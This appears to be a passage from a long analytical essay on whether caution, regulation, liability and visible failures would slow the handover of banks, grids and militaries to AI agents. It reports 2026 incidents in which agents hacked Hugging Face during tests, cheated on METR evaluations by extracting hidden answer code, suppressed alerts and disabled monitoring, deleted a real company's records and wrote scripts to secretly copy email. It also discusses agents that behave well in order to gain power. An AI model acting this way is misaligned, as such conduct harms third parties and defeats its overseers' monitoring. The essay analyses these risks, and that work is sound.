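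Juries can make delegation to AI expensive even without the support of most voters. In August 2025 a jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software. That verdict gives every carmaker a reason to be careful, but the jury could identify the victim, the vehicle and the manufacturer. After a market crash involving thousands of trading agents, a pension fund would have trouble proving whose agent caused its losses, and the firm responsible might already be bankrupt.

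Employees have an advantage over the public because they know what their employer is building. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on Maven, a US military AI project, and Google let the contract expire. Other companies continued the work, so the military still got the software. The protest's effect on Google lasted several years, until the company dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in 2025.

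Delegation also removes some of the people who could refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. If an army replaces such soldiers with machines that reliably follow orders, its leaders no longer need the soldiers' agreement. This would be most dangerous in an authoritarian state, where people can't vote the government out and may have no independent court to appeal to. Officials there do sometimes give way to protests, though. In 2013 the Chinese city of Jiangmen cancelled a planned uranium processing plant after protests by residents, who knew where it was going to be built.

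### Nuclear power and modified crops

Public distrust has stopped profitable or useful technologies before. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but never opened it, because voters narrowly rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But France built enough reactors to supply about two-thirds of its electricity, and China paused new approvals after the 2011 Fukushima accident but then resumed building. Cost also contributed to these differences, since reactors often ran far over budget and some countries had cheaper alternatives.

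Genetically modified crops divided countries in a similar way. Most American maize and soya is genetically modified, while European farmers grow very little of it. Modified food carried a label in Europe, and supermarkets there didn't want to sell it. But Europe still imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed, and the meat and milk from those animals need no such label. Distrust kept modified crops out of products where shoppers would notice them, but farmers continued to use them as feed. A bank could likewise keep human advisers in its branches while agents moved its money.

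These examples give the sceptics good reason to expect that some countries will refuse to delegate some tasks, but they also show that a refusal in one country doesn't spread everywhere. Refusing reactors or crops that other countries accepted was usually bearable. Austria could get electricity from other sources, Europe could buy soya from abroad, and their neighbours' different choices didn't put either at risk of invasion.

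Public opposition has had less effect on weapons. Germany gave up nuclear power, but by most accounts it still hosts American nuclear bombs under a NATO arrangement. In 1983 huge crowds in West Germany, Britain and other countries protested against new American nuclear missiles, but NATO deployed them anyway. A 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union later removed them. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to the treaty, but it let NATO give up its missiles without leaving the Soviet ones in place. Voters who want their own army to keep requiring human approval would probably have a better chance if they could demand the same of a rival army, although the rival's citizens may not be free to join them.

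## Would cautious institutions stop the handover?

Institutions have reasons to be careful even when the public isn't watching. If a payment agent sends wages to the wrong accounts, the bank has to trace the money, compensate its customers and explain the mistake to its regulator. Sceptics expect consequences like these to slow delegation so much that people will have decades to learn how to control AI agents.

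### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI could matter as much as electricity, but expect its effects to take decades. Narayanan still expected that timescale in Yascha Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026).

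Inventing a method, such as the large language model, can be quick. Turning it into useful products takes longer, and diffusion, in which organisations learn to work with those products, takes longest. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because their owners had to redesign the buildings, reorganise the work and train people differently.

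AI should spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but companies could safely add only a limited number of cars at each stage, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to have to prove themselves on minor tasks before anyone trusts them with important ones. If a robot is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone considers it for a power station.

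Ordinary caution should catch clumsy agents. It might miss the influence-seeking agents described in Christiano's 2019 post, which behave well on minor tasks because that gets them more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect AI to help detect it. If they are right, safety depends on solving that engineering problem as well as on ordinary caution.

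They also argue that carelessness loses money. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Cruise fell behind its more careful competitor Waymo, partly because it lost its licence. Social media companies could neglect safety because it was hard to prove that their products had caused a particular harm. A customer whose payment goes missing knows whom to blame, as after a car crash. But a market panic involving agents from hundreds of firms would be hard to blame on any one of them, so a bank could work to prevent missing payments and still neglect the risk of a panic.

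Narayanan and Kapoor think that if a person had to approve every action, that person would usually approve without checking, or the institution would lose to a less safe competitor. They therefore prefer audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, permissions limited to what the task requires, and automatic stops like the circuit breakers on stock exchanges. The bank could let its agent release payments of up to £10,000 to familiar payees, hold all other payments for an hour, and keep records that the agent can't alter. If they are right, delegation could become very common while people kept effective control. The scenario would then fail at its third claim, even though its second had come true.

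Their case leaves out military AI, which is a large gap. They also concede that a big enough company could do catastrophic damage before its carelessness put it out of business.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a response to the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. They admitted that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing models, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They concluded that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI had not used them. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

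The admission about precautions matters most here, because OpenAI left out protections that already existed even though it presumably knew more about its agents than any bank will. The incidents are strong evidence that AI developers can be careless. They are only weak evidence about developers' customers, because a company racing to release new models is a poor guide to how a grid operator will behave under compulsory reliability standards and the threat of large fines.

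Narayanan and Kapoor thought one of their main predictions had been correct. Bad behaviour by the agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is encouraging, but any agents that hid their actions well would be missing from the evidence.

### How long can an agent work without failing?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures agents' capability by the length of the tasks they can do. Task length is how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

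The two horizons can differ greatly. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A programmer can use an agent that fails half the time because she can throw away the bad attempts, but a bank can't throw away payments it has already sent.

METR estimates these horizons by fitting a curve to the results. A simple version is

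chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 give a b of about 0.58. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. Nobody should take that number literally, because a few badly designed tasks would be enough to distort it. But it does show that a long 50% horizon says very little about whether an agent is ready for work that needs 99% reliability.

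Models have improved a lot since then. By May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful.

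In March, METR (2026) also warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models completed more of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A bank's auditors should worry too, since an agent that can cheat on METR's tests might also cheat on theirs.

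Real work may be harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that the tasks agents can handle there are much shorter than METR's chart implies. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but staff may give better agents vaguer and more difficult jobs, which would hide some of the improvement.

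*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% on its benchmark, which includes finance and quantitative trading. The benchmark is deliberately very difficult, so the score doesn't mean agents would fail at 88% of a bank's ordinary work.

### Why 99% isn't enough

Suppose the payment agent gets each action right 99% of the time and takes 1,000 actions a day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a day without any is

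0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. On an average day the agent makes ten mistakes.

| Success rate for each action | Chance of 1,000 actions without a mistake | Average number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.999% | 99% | 0.01 |

To have a 99% chance of getting through the day without a mistake, the agent can make only about one mistake in 100,000 actions. This helps explain why an impressive demonstration can take years to become a dependable product. Kapoor, Narayanan and Stephan Rabanser found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly (*Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, February 2026, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*).

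The agent doesn't have to be perfect if something else catches its mistakes. If a separate check stops 99 of every 100 mistakes, an agent that is right 99% of the time makes only one uncaught mistake in every 10,000 actions. The chance of a day without an uncaught mistake rises to 90%. This is a good argument for the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it holds only if the check doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent.

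Mistakes may also cluster. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and fails at 1% of them, it might make ten mistakes every day, or it might work perfectly for 99 days and get everything wrong on the hundredth. Ten mistakes a day would soon make the bank cautious, but after 99 perfect days it might get rid of its clerks. If other banks use the same model, their agents could all fail on the same day.

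### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of this caution into law. Its rules for high-risk systems cover AI used as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers must assess the risks, test accuracy and security, design the system so that people can override or stop it, and help its overseers stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must appoint trained overseers, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend a system if they think it poses a serious risk. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

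These duties leave out much of the three critical systems in the scenario. Software that trades a battery's electricity for profit may not count as a safety component. In finance, the high-risk list includes systems that score people for credit, but exempts fraud detection and doesn't mention trading or payments. The Act excludes military uses.

The duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amendment postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Utilities now have another 16 months to install systems before the duties begin, and the Act generally exempts systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly.

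### Who pays when an agent fails?

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful even where no regulator has written a rule. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. New EU rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, let people claim compensation for injuries and some property damage caused by defective software, including AI, without proving that its maker was negligent.

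But a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a trading firm worth €1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing €50 billion of damage. The expected damage is €500 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss is at most €10 million, because it would go bankrupt and other people would bear the rest. In the two-rival game, L includes only the firm's €10 million. Liability should therefore prevent many ordinary accidents but do much less to prevent a collapse of the whole financial system.

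Insurers can make a company more careful by refusing to cover its AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI supplier's mistake. Those thousands of losses would be a correlated failure. A bank without cover would have to pay for such mistakes itself, or limit its agents until an insurer would cover them.

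Governments can remove this pressure from insurers if they want the technology badly enough. When private insurers would not cover the full cost of a large nuclear accident, Congress limited the industry's liability in 1957 and promised public money to help pay for one. It could do something similar for AI. Insurance has almost no effect on armies, which don't buy it for their weapons.

### Buying and checking

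Large institutions buy software slowly. A bank's security, legal and risk departments may each have to approve an agent, and any of them can demand changes. The contract can require the supplier to provide logs, announce changes to the model and let the bank switch the agent off. Since 2024 the Bank of England has expected many large banks to keep a list of their models, rank them by risk and have each one checked by people who didn't build it.

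These checks are probably the most important everyday limit on the handover, because they happen before the agent has any authority. They work best on software that stays the same. If the supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, the agent in use may no longer be the one the auditors approved. An annual audit would then be much less useful than tests the bank repeats after every change.

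### How could caution fail?

Officials can suspend rules in an emergency. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, the US Department of Energy let power stations exceed pollution limits to keep the electricity on. A utility under attack by hostile AI agents might similarly let its own agents act without approval, because its staff couldn't respond quickly enough. White House guidance from April 2025 already lets civilian agencies waive safeguards for high-impact AI if those safeguards would seriously obstruct critical work.

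Sceptics can reply that a frightened operator is more likely to use something it has tested than to give new powers to an unfamiliar agent. That seems right, unless the agent has already been advising the control room for years. They can also reply that emergency measures expire, but this is less reassuring because the measures can be renewed. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered a Michigan coal plant, which was about to close, to keep running for 90 days, then repeatedly renewed the order.

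An institution might also delegate without deciding to. Suppose the bank buys software that recommends which business customers should get more credit. A year later, an update lets the software change credit limits itself, and the setting is on by default. The board never discussed this, and the people who approved the purchase have moved to other jobs. Updates to ordinary software already spread mistakes this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks, airlines and hospitals whose staff had not approved it.

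Sceptics answer that an update can't use powers the bank never gave the software. If the software's account can read credit limits but not change them, the new feature won't work until somebody grants it permission. EU financial firms have also had to keep a register of their technology suppliers since January 2025. This is a good answer where institutions keep permissions narrow. But many firms in the Bank of England's survey had only a limited understanding of the AI they had bought, and software often gets broad permissions because that makes it easier to install.

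Rules may take effect after AI agents are already in use, as the EU's postponement shows. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation can be too slow, but point out that most dangerous industries already have strict rules that apply with or without AI. A bank must still check who its customers are, and a utility must keep the grid stable. Such rules protect people better when they require a result than when they depend on a person doing the work, as the exam requirement for grid operators does.

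Agents' improving reliability is the hardest problem for the sceptics. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than a bank's clerks, the bank loses its best reason for refusing to delegate, and keeping the clerks might even harm customers. Sceptics can reply that delegation would then be sensible, that the bank could still limit and monitor the agent, and that institutions would take a long time to be convinced that agents are reliable.

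How long institutions should test an agent depends on which mistakes matter. As a rough rule, if an agent completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. A bank could show in a few days that its agent fails at fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary payments, because it would need only about 3,000 payments. To show that the agent fails in fewer than one in 100 financial crises, the bank would need about 300 crises, which would take 3,000 years at a rate of one every ten years.

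Simulations could provide more examples of crises, but only of those somebody thought to simulate. A cautious bank would therefore keep a way to run payments without the agent, however good the agent's record became. This backup costs money every year and may appear useless for decades, which makes it easy to cut when the bank needs to save money.

### What would count as evidence?

Narayanan and Kapoor say the speed at which people adopt new AI applications will be important to watch. For the handover scenario, the most useful measure is how quickly regulated operators let agents act without approval. The Bank of England's 2026 survey, which found that very few firms had given agents broad autonomy, is a good baseline.

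If a third of British financial firms let agents make payments or trades without human approval by 2029, sceptics of the handover scenario will have been wrong about how fast agents spread. They will also have been wrong about control if those firms have stopped testing the agents' limits and can no longer work without them. Defenders of the scenario should change their minds if most banks and grid operators keep human approval for years without losing business, even though agents have become much more reliable and cheaper than staff. Their case would also be weaker if operators regularly took authority back from agents that performed badly.

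A survey can test this only if it asks how much money or electricity an agent can control before a person must intervene, and when the institution last ran without the agent. It should also ask about agents inside software that the institution bought for another purpose, since respondents may not know they have any.

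## Would visible failures stop the handover?

Sceptics expect accidents to hold back AI agents even if distrust and caution don't. An agent able to paralyse a country's payments would probably paralyse one bank's payments first. That bank would take back some of the agent's authority, and other banks and their regulators would notice. A failure that people survive and learn from is called a warning shot. Exchanges added circuit breakers for individual shares after the flash crash, and Congress made grid reliability standards compulsory after the 2003 blackout, so it is reasonable to expect a similar response to AI failures.

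### Can people fix small failures too well?

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects people to understand that AI systems sometimes fail badly, but not how much danger this poses to society as a whole. Prevention may also be expensive, so they may not act until they get a clear warning. But if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning.

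Suppose the payment agent sends 20 payments to the wrong accounts one night. Its supplier fixes the fault by morning, and the customers get their money back. Something similar happens every few months for five years, and nobody outside the bank hears about it. Each fix improves the agent, and the bank trusts it with larger payments, but the faults that appear only in a crisis remain.

Aviation suggests that this worry doesn't apply to every kind of failure. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA. Airlines and regulators have used such reports to fix many small problems, and fatal crashes have become much rarer. This works because near misses and crashes often have the same causes. Christiano's argument applies when small and large failures have different causes. That could be true of agents that behave well until a crisis gives them a reason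 not to, and of correlated failures, which one bank can't experience alone. It seems much less likely for ordinary bugs.

People can also stop reacting to warnings that come too often. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counts reported incidents in which people lost control of AI. According to Hindustan Times, it counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, and most of the incidents were presumably minor. But people can't stay alarmed about something that happens 11 times a day. In hospitals, bedside monitors sound so many unimportant alarms that nurses sometimes miss a serious one.

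### What turns a failure into a reform?

A failure seems most likely to lead to reform when:

- people see it;
- they identify the right cause;
- it does enough harm to justify an expensive change;
- it leaves enough intact for people to make the change;
- they have a workable alternative.

The Boeing 737 MAX met all of these conditions, but only after a second crash. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

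On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar malfunction, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed two days later and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and Congress tightened the rules for approving new aircraft. After the first crash, it had been easy to focus on the airline's maintenance and the pilots' actions, which investigators did criticise. A bank could similarly blame its agent's first serious failure on the staff supervising it.

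The British Post Office made that kind of mistake for about 20 years. It introduced its Horizon accounting software, made by Fujitsu, in 1999. Bugs in Horizon made money appear to be missing from local branches. The Post Office insisted that the software was reliable, demanded the money from the people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. Some went to prison or lost their homes, and some killed themselves.

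The Post Office's Horizon accounting software did easily enough harm to justify reform, but the harm fell on one branch at a time, so each case looked like a separate theft. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Computer Weekly reported the branch managers' complaints in 2009. A High Court judge confirmed in 2019 that bugs could have caused the losses, and Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024, a few months after a television drama about the case. Branches were still using Horizon in 2025 because the Post Office had no replacement ready.

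The failure caused by the faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 was easy to see and explain. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairing the affected computers took days. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. Microsoft started work on letting security software run outside the core of Windows, where a single fault can crash the whole computer.

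But nearly all of CrowdStrike's customers stayed. Competing products often had the same deep access to Windows, so changing supplier would have cost money without making a company much safer. The reforms made another bad update less likely but did little to reduce the dependence on a few suppliers. Similarly, if an AI model shared by many banks failed, the supplier could correct the fault within hours and every bank could go back to using the model.

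### The warning shots of 2026

OpenAI itself called the July intrusion into Hugging Face a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills at the time. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July. It announced the incident two days later.

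Smaller incidents had come first, as sceptics would expect. California sued OpenAI in November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the complaint. The state alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that OpenAI itself reported to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed that each of those cases was a cyberattack, and the court has not ruled.

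The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to dismiss as one company's bad luck because other developers disclosed similar incidents. Between July and September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during tests. In one, a model was supposed to attack a fictional company but reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Meta also reported a case in early August.

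People still disagree about the cause. Stuart Russell says OpenAI asked its agents to do well on a hacking exam, and they stole information from another company to do so. OpenAI likewise called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. On this view, the agents did roughly what their training had taught them, and calling them rogue is misleading. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) adds that, according to some observers, people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

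This explanation weakens the incident as evidence that AI agents seek power for themselves, but it is much less reassuring for a bank. The exam score was a proxy objective that the agents could improve by cheating, and the payment agent's fraud figures are also a proxy that it could improve by cheating.

Which cause people blame also affects the remedy. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth before safety, and he wants a court to change how the company operates. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If OpenAI is right, changing one company would not be enough. But a widespread problem can still result from carelessness, and the companies compete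 under much the same pressures.

Future failures may be harder to see. Bonta cites OpenAI's report in early October that some agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions.

### Did the brakes work?

The incidents led to several responses within five months.

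| Date in 2026 | Response | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down powerful AI systems | No vote |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI development | No binding agreement |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
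| Late September | OpenAI calls off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A newer version came out on 17 November |
| 29 September | Six technology chief executives sign a safety accord with President Trump | Voluntary |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | No ruling |

A sceptic could reasonably see OpenAI's response to one incident as evidence that a visible failure can lead a developer to stop and fix problems. The company paused training after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut off internet access before it resumed training. It also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

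Calling off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more expensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that honesty was among the problems. OpenAI cancelled the launch while competing fiercely for business customers, and no court or regulator had forced it to. This is evidence that competition does not always override caution.

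Defenders of the scenario can answer that OpenAI chose when to stop and when to restart. The training pause was brief, and METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic was due to start selling shares to the public. The release came seven weeks after OpenAI cancelled the previous version and nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

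A short delay can still be useful if it produces a safer model. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. This happened a few weeks earlier, probably after the security overhaul, which would mean the overhaul had not ended such behaviour. But this time the agent never ran the scripts, so no email went out.

The government has responded mostly with voluntary measures. Trump's executive order of 2 June, issued before the Hugging Face intrusion, set up a way for developers to give the government early access to powerful models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The incidents didn't change Trump's general approach. The September accord relies largely on auditors inside and outside the companies, and he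 has encouraged industry "self-policing", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

Congress has proposed stronger measures, but the first, the shutdown bill, might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop an AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

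By December, three broader bills would have created a regulator able to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Another bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim says this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, the government already has more influence over releases than its voluntary rules suggest. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

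November's elections may make a law more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. But overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them.

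For now, the less favourable reading seems more accurate, because most of these steps depend on companies continuing to agree to them. They also apply mainly to developers. A safer model would help everyone who uses it, but none of the measures limits what a bank, grid operator or army may delegate. Some American banks reportedly restricted their agents, but the Pentagon, which has the most dangerous systems, does not seem to have taken the incidents as a reason to delegate less. It proposed its Autonomous Warfare Command in October, three months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

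### When AI gets the blame

Failures in November that looked unrelated showed how hard it can be to tell whether AI was responsible. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November. The next day, the FAA grounded flights across the United States for nearly five hours. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems on 16 November, followed a day later by Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency.

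On the evening of 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on Fox News that "super intelligence" might be to blame. He was relaying a theory from a technology expert he didn't name that AI programs able to rewrite their own code were overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that he offered no technical evidence. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) explains that the Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the claim sounded more dramatic than it was.

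The investigations pointed to ordinary faults. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect present since July. On 12 November, a routine switch between systems sent extra traffic through the affected servers while about 14% were already unavailable. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded those too, until more than 80% had failed. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with it, and the head of the FAA said he had "zero evidence" of an AI-related cause for the flight stoppage, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

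These explanations didn't satisfy everyone. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the security executive T.J. Marlin called coincidence across so many critical systems "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or other dependency, possibly AI. How improbable it is depends on how often such failures normally happen. If large organisations together average one newsworthy outage a week, and the outages are independent, six or more should happen in the same week about once in 32 years. If they average two, it should happen about once every 14 months. Journalists also look harder for outages after the first few, so a bad week can seem more unusual than it is.

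AI might have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies must repair many systems at once, which strains older ones. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, relays a similar view from security specialists. AI could plausibly cause outages this way without any agent going rogue, but this explanation doesn't obviously fit the two best-documented failures. Microsoft's defect was four months old, and the FAA's trouble began when a contractor installed a new router during a routine replacement of copper wire.

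Even the router has more than one explanation. The contractor, L3Harris, said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and had flooded the network with messages. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the company thinks a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new device, told Burke (2026, *L3Harris Technologies*) that the device had worked exactly as configured. The FAA had not independently confirmed L3Harris's findings when the company announced them, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*.

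Political leaders acted before anyone settled the question. WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy nearly doubled his request for FAA funding, to $50 billion, and that Trump said Congress seemed "very receptive" to providing it. The equipment is old, so more money may well be sensible, but replacing it will involve many more installations like the one that started the trouble. A visible failure can create pressure to act, but people can still choose the explanation that supports what they already wanted to do.

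People may blame AI for a failure it didn't cause or overlook its role in one it did. If officials blame AI for a router fault, people may take less notice when an agent does cause an outage. If a bank calls its agent's mistake a software bug, other banks with the same agent may not check theirs. The people who know most about a failure are often those who might have to pay for it, as with the Post Office and Fujitsu in the Horizon case. Independent investigators with a legal right to an agent's records would help. Compulsory incident reporting is among the leading proposals in Congress.

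## Could the people in charge overrule the agents or take control back?

Suppose investigators get the payment agent's records and show that it caused a serious failure, and the bank's board votes to stop using it. The board has the authority to do this but may be unable to. People can lose effective control of an agent because they have too little time to check its decisions, understand too little to see what is wrong with them, or trust the agent too much to look. They can also lose control when they see the problem clearly but have no other way to do the work.

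### Too little time

A bank operator who needs two minutes to check each of an AI agent's decisions can check 240 in an eight-hour shift. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions in that time, she can check 2.4% of them. Checking them all would take 42 operators, and the bank probably bought the agent to avoid employing that many people. She still has the right to veto any decision, but if the agent makes ten times as many, she can check only 0.24% of them.

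A manager can supervise only so many people well, and organisation researchers study this problem as the span of control. The same problem arises when people oversee AI agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that institutions need to know how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many mistakes. The number should be smaller for sensitive work, which makes oversight of that work more expensive.

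In war, people can have too little time to check even a single decision. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

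Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the main phase of the war. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were these friendly aircraft. With more time, the crews might have asked how likely an enemy attack was in the first place, as Petrov did in 1983. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that coalition forces controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft there had to be American or British. He thought a system that confused aircraft with missiles needed much stricter firing rules. Officers had plenty of time before the war to write them.

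### Too little understanding

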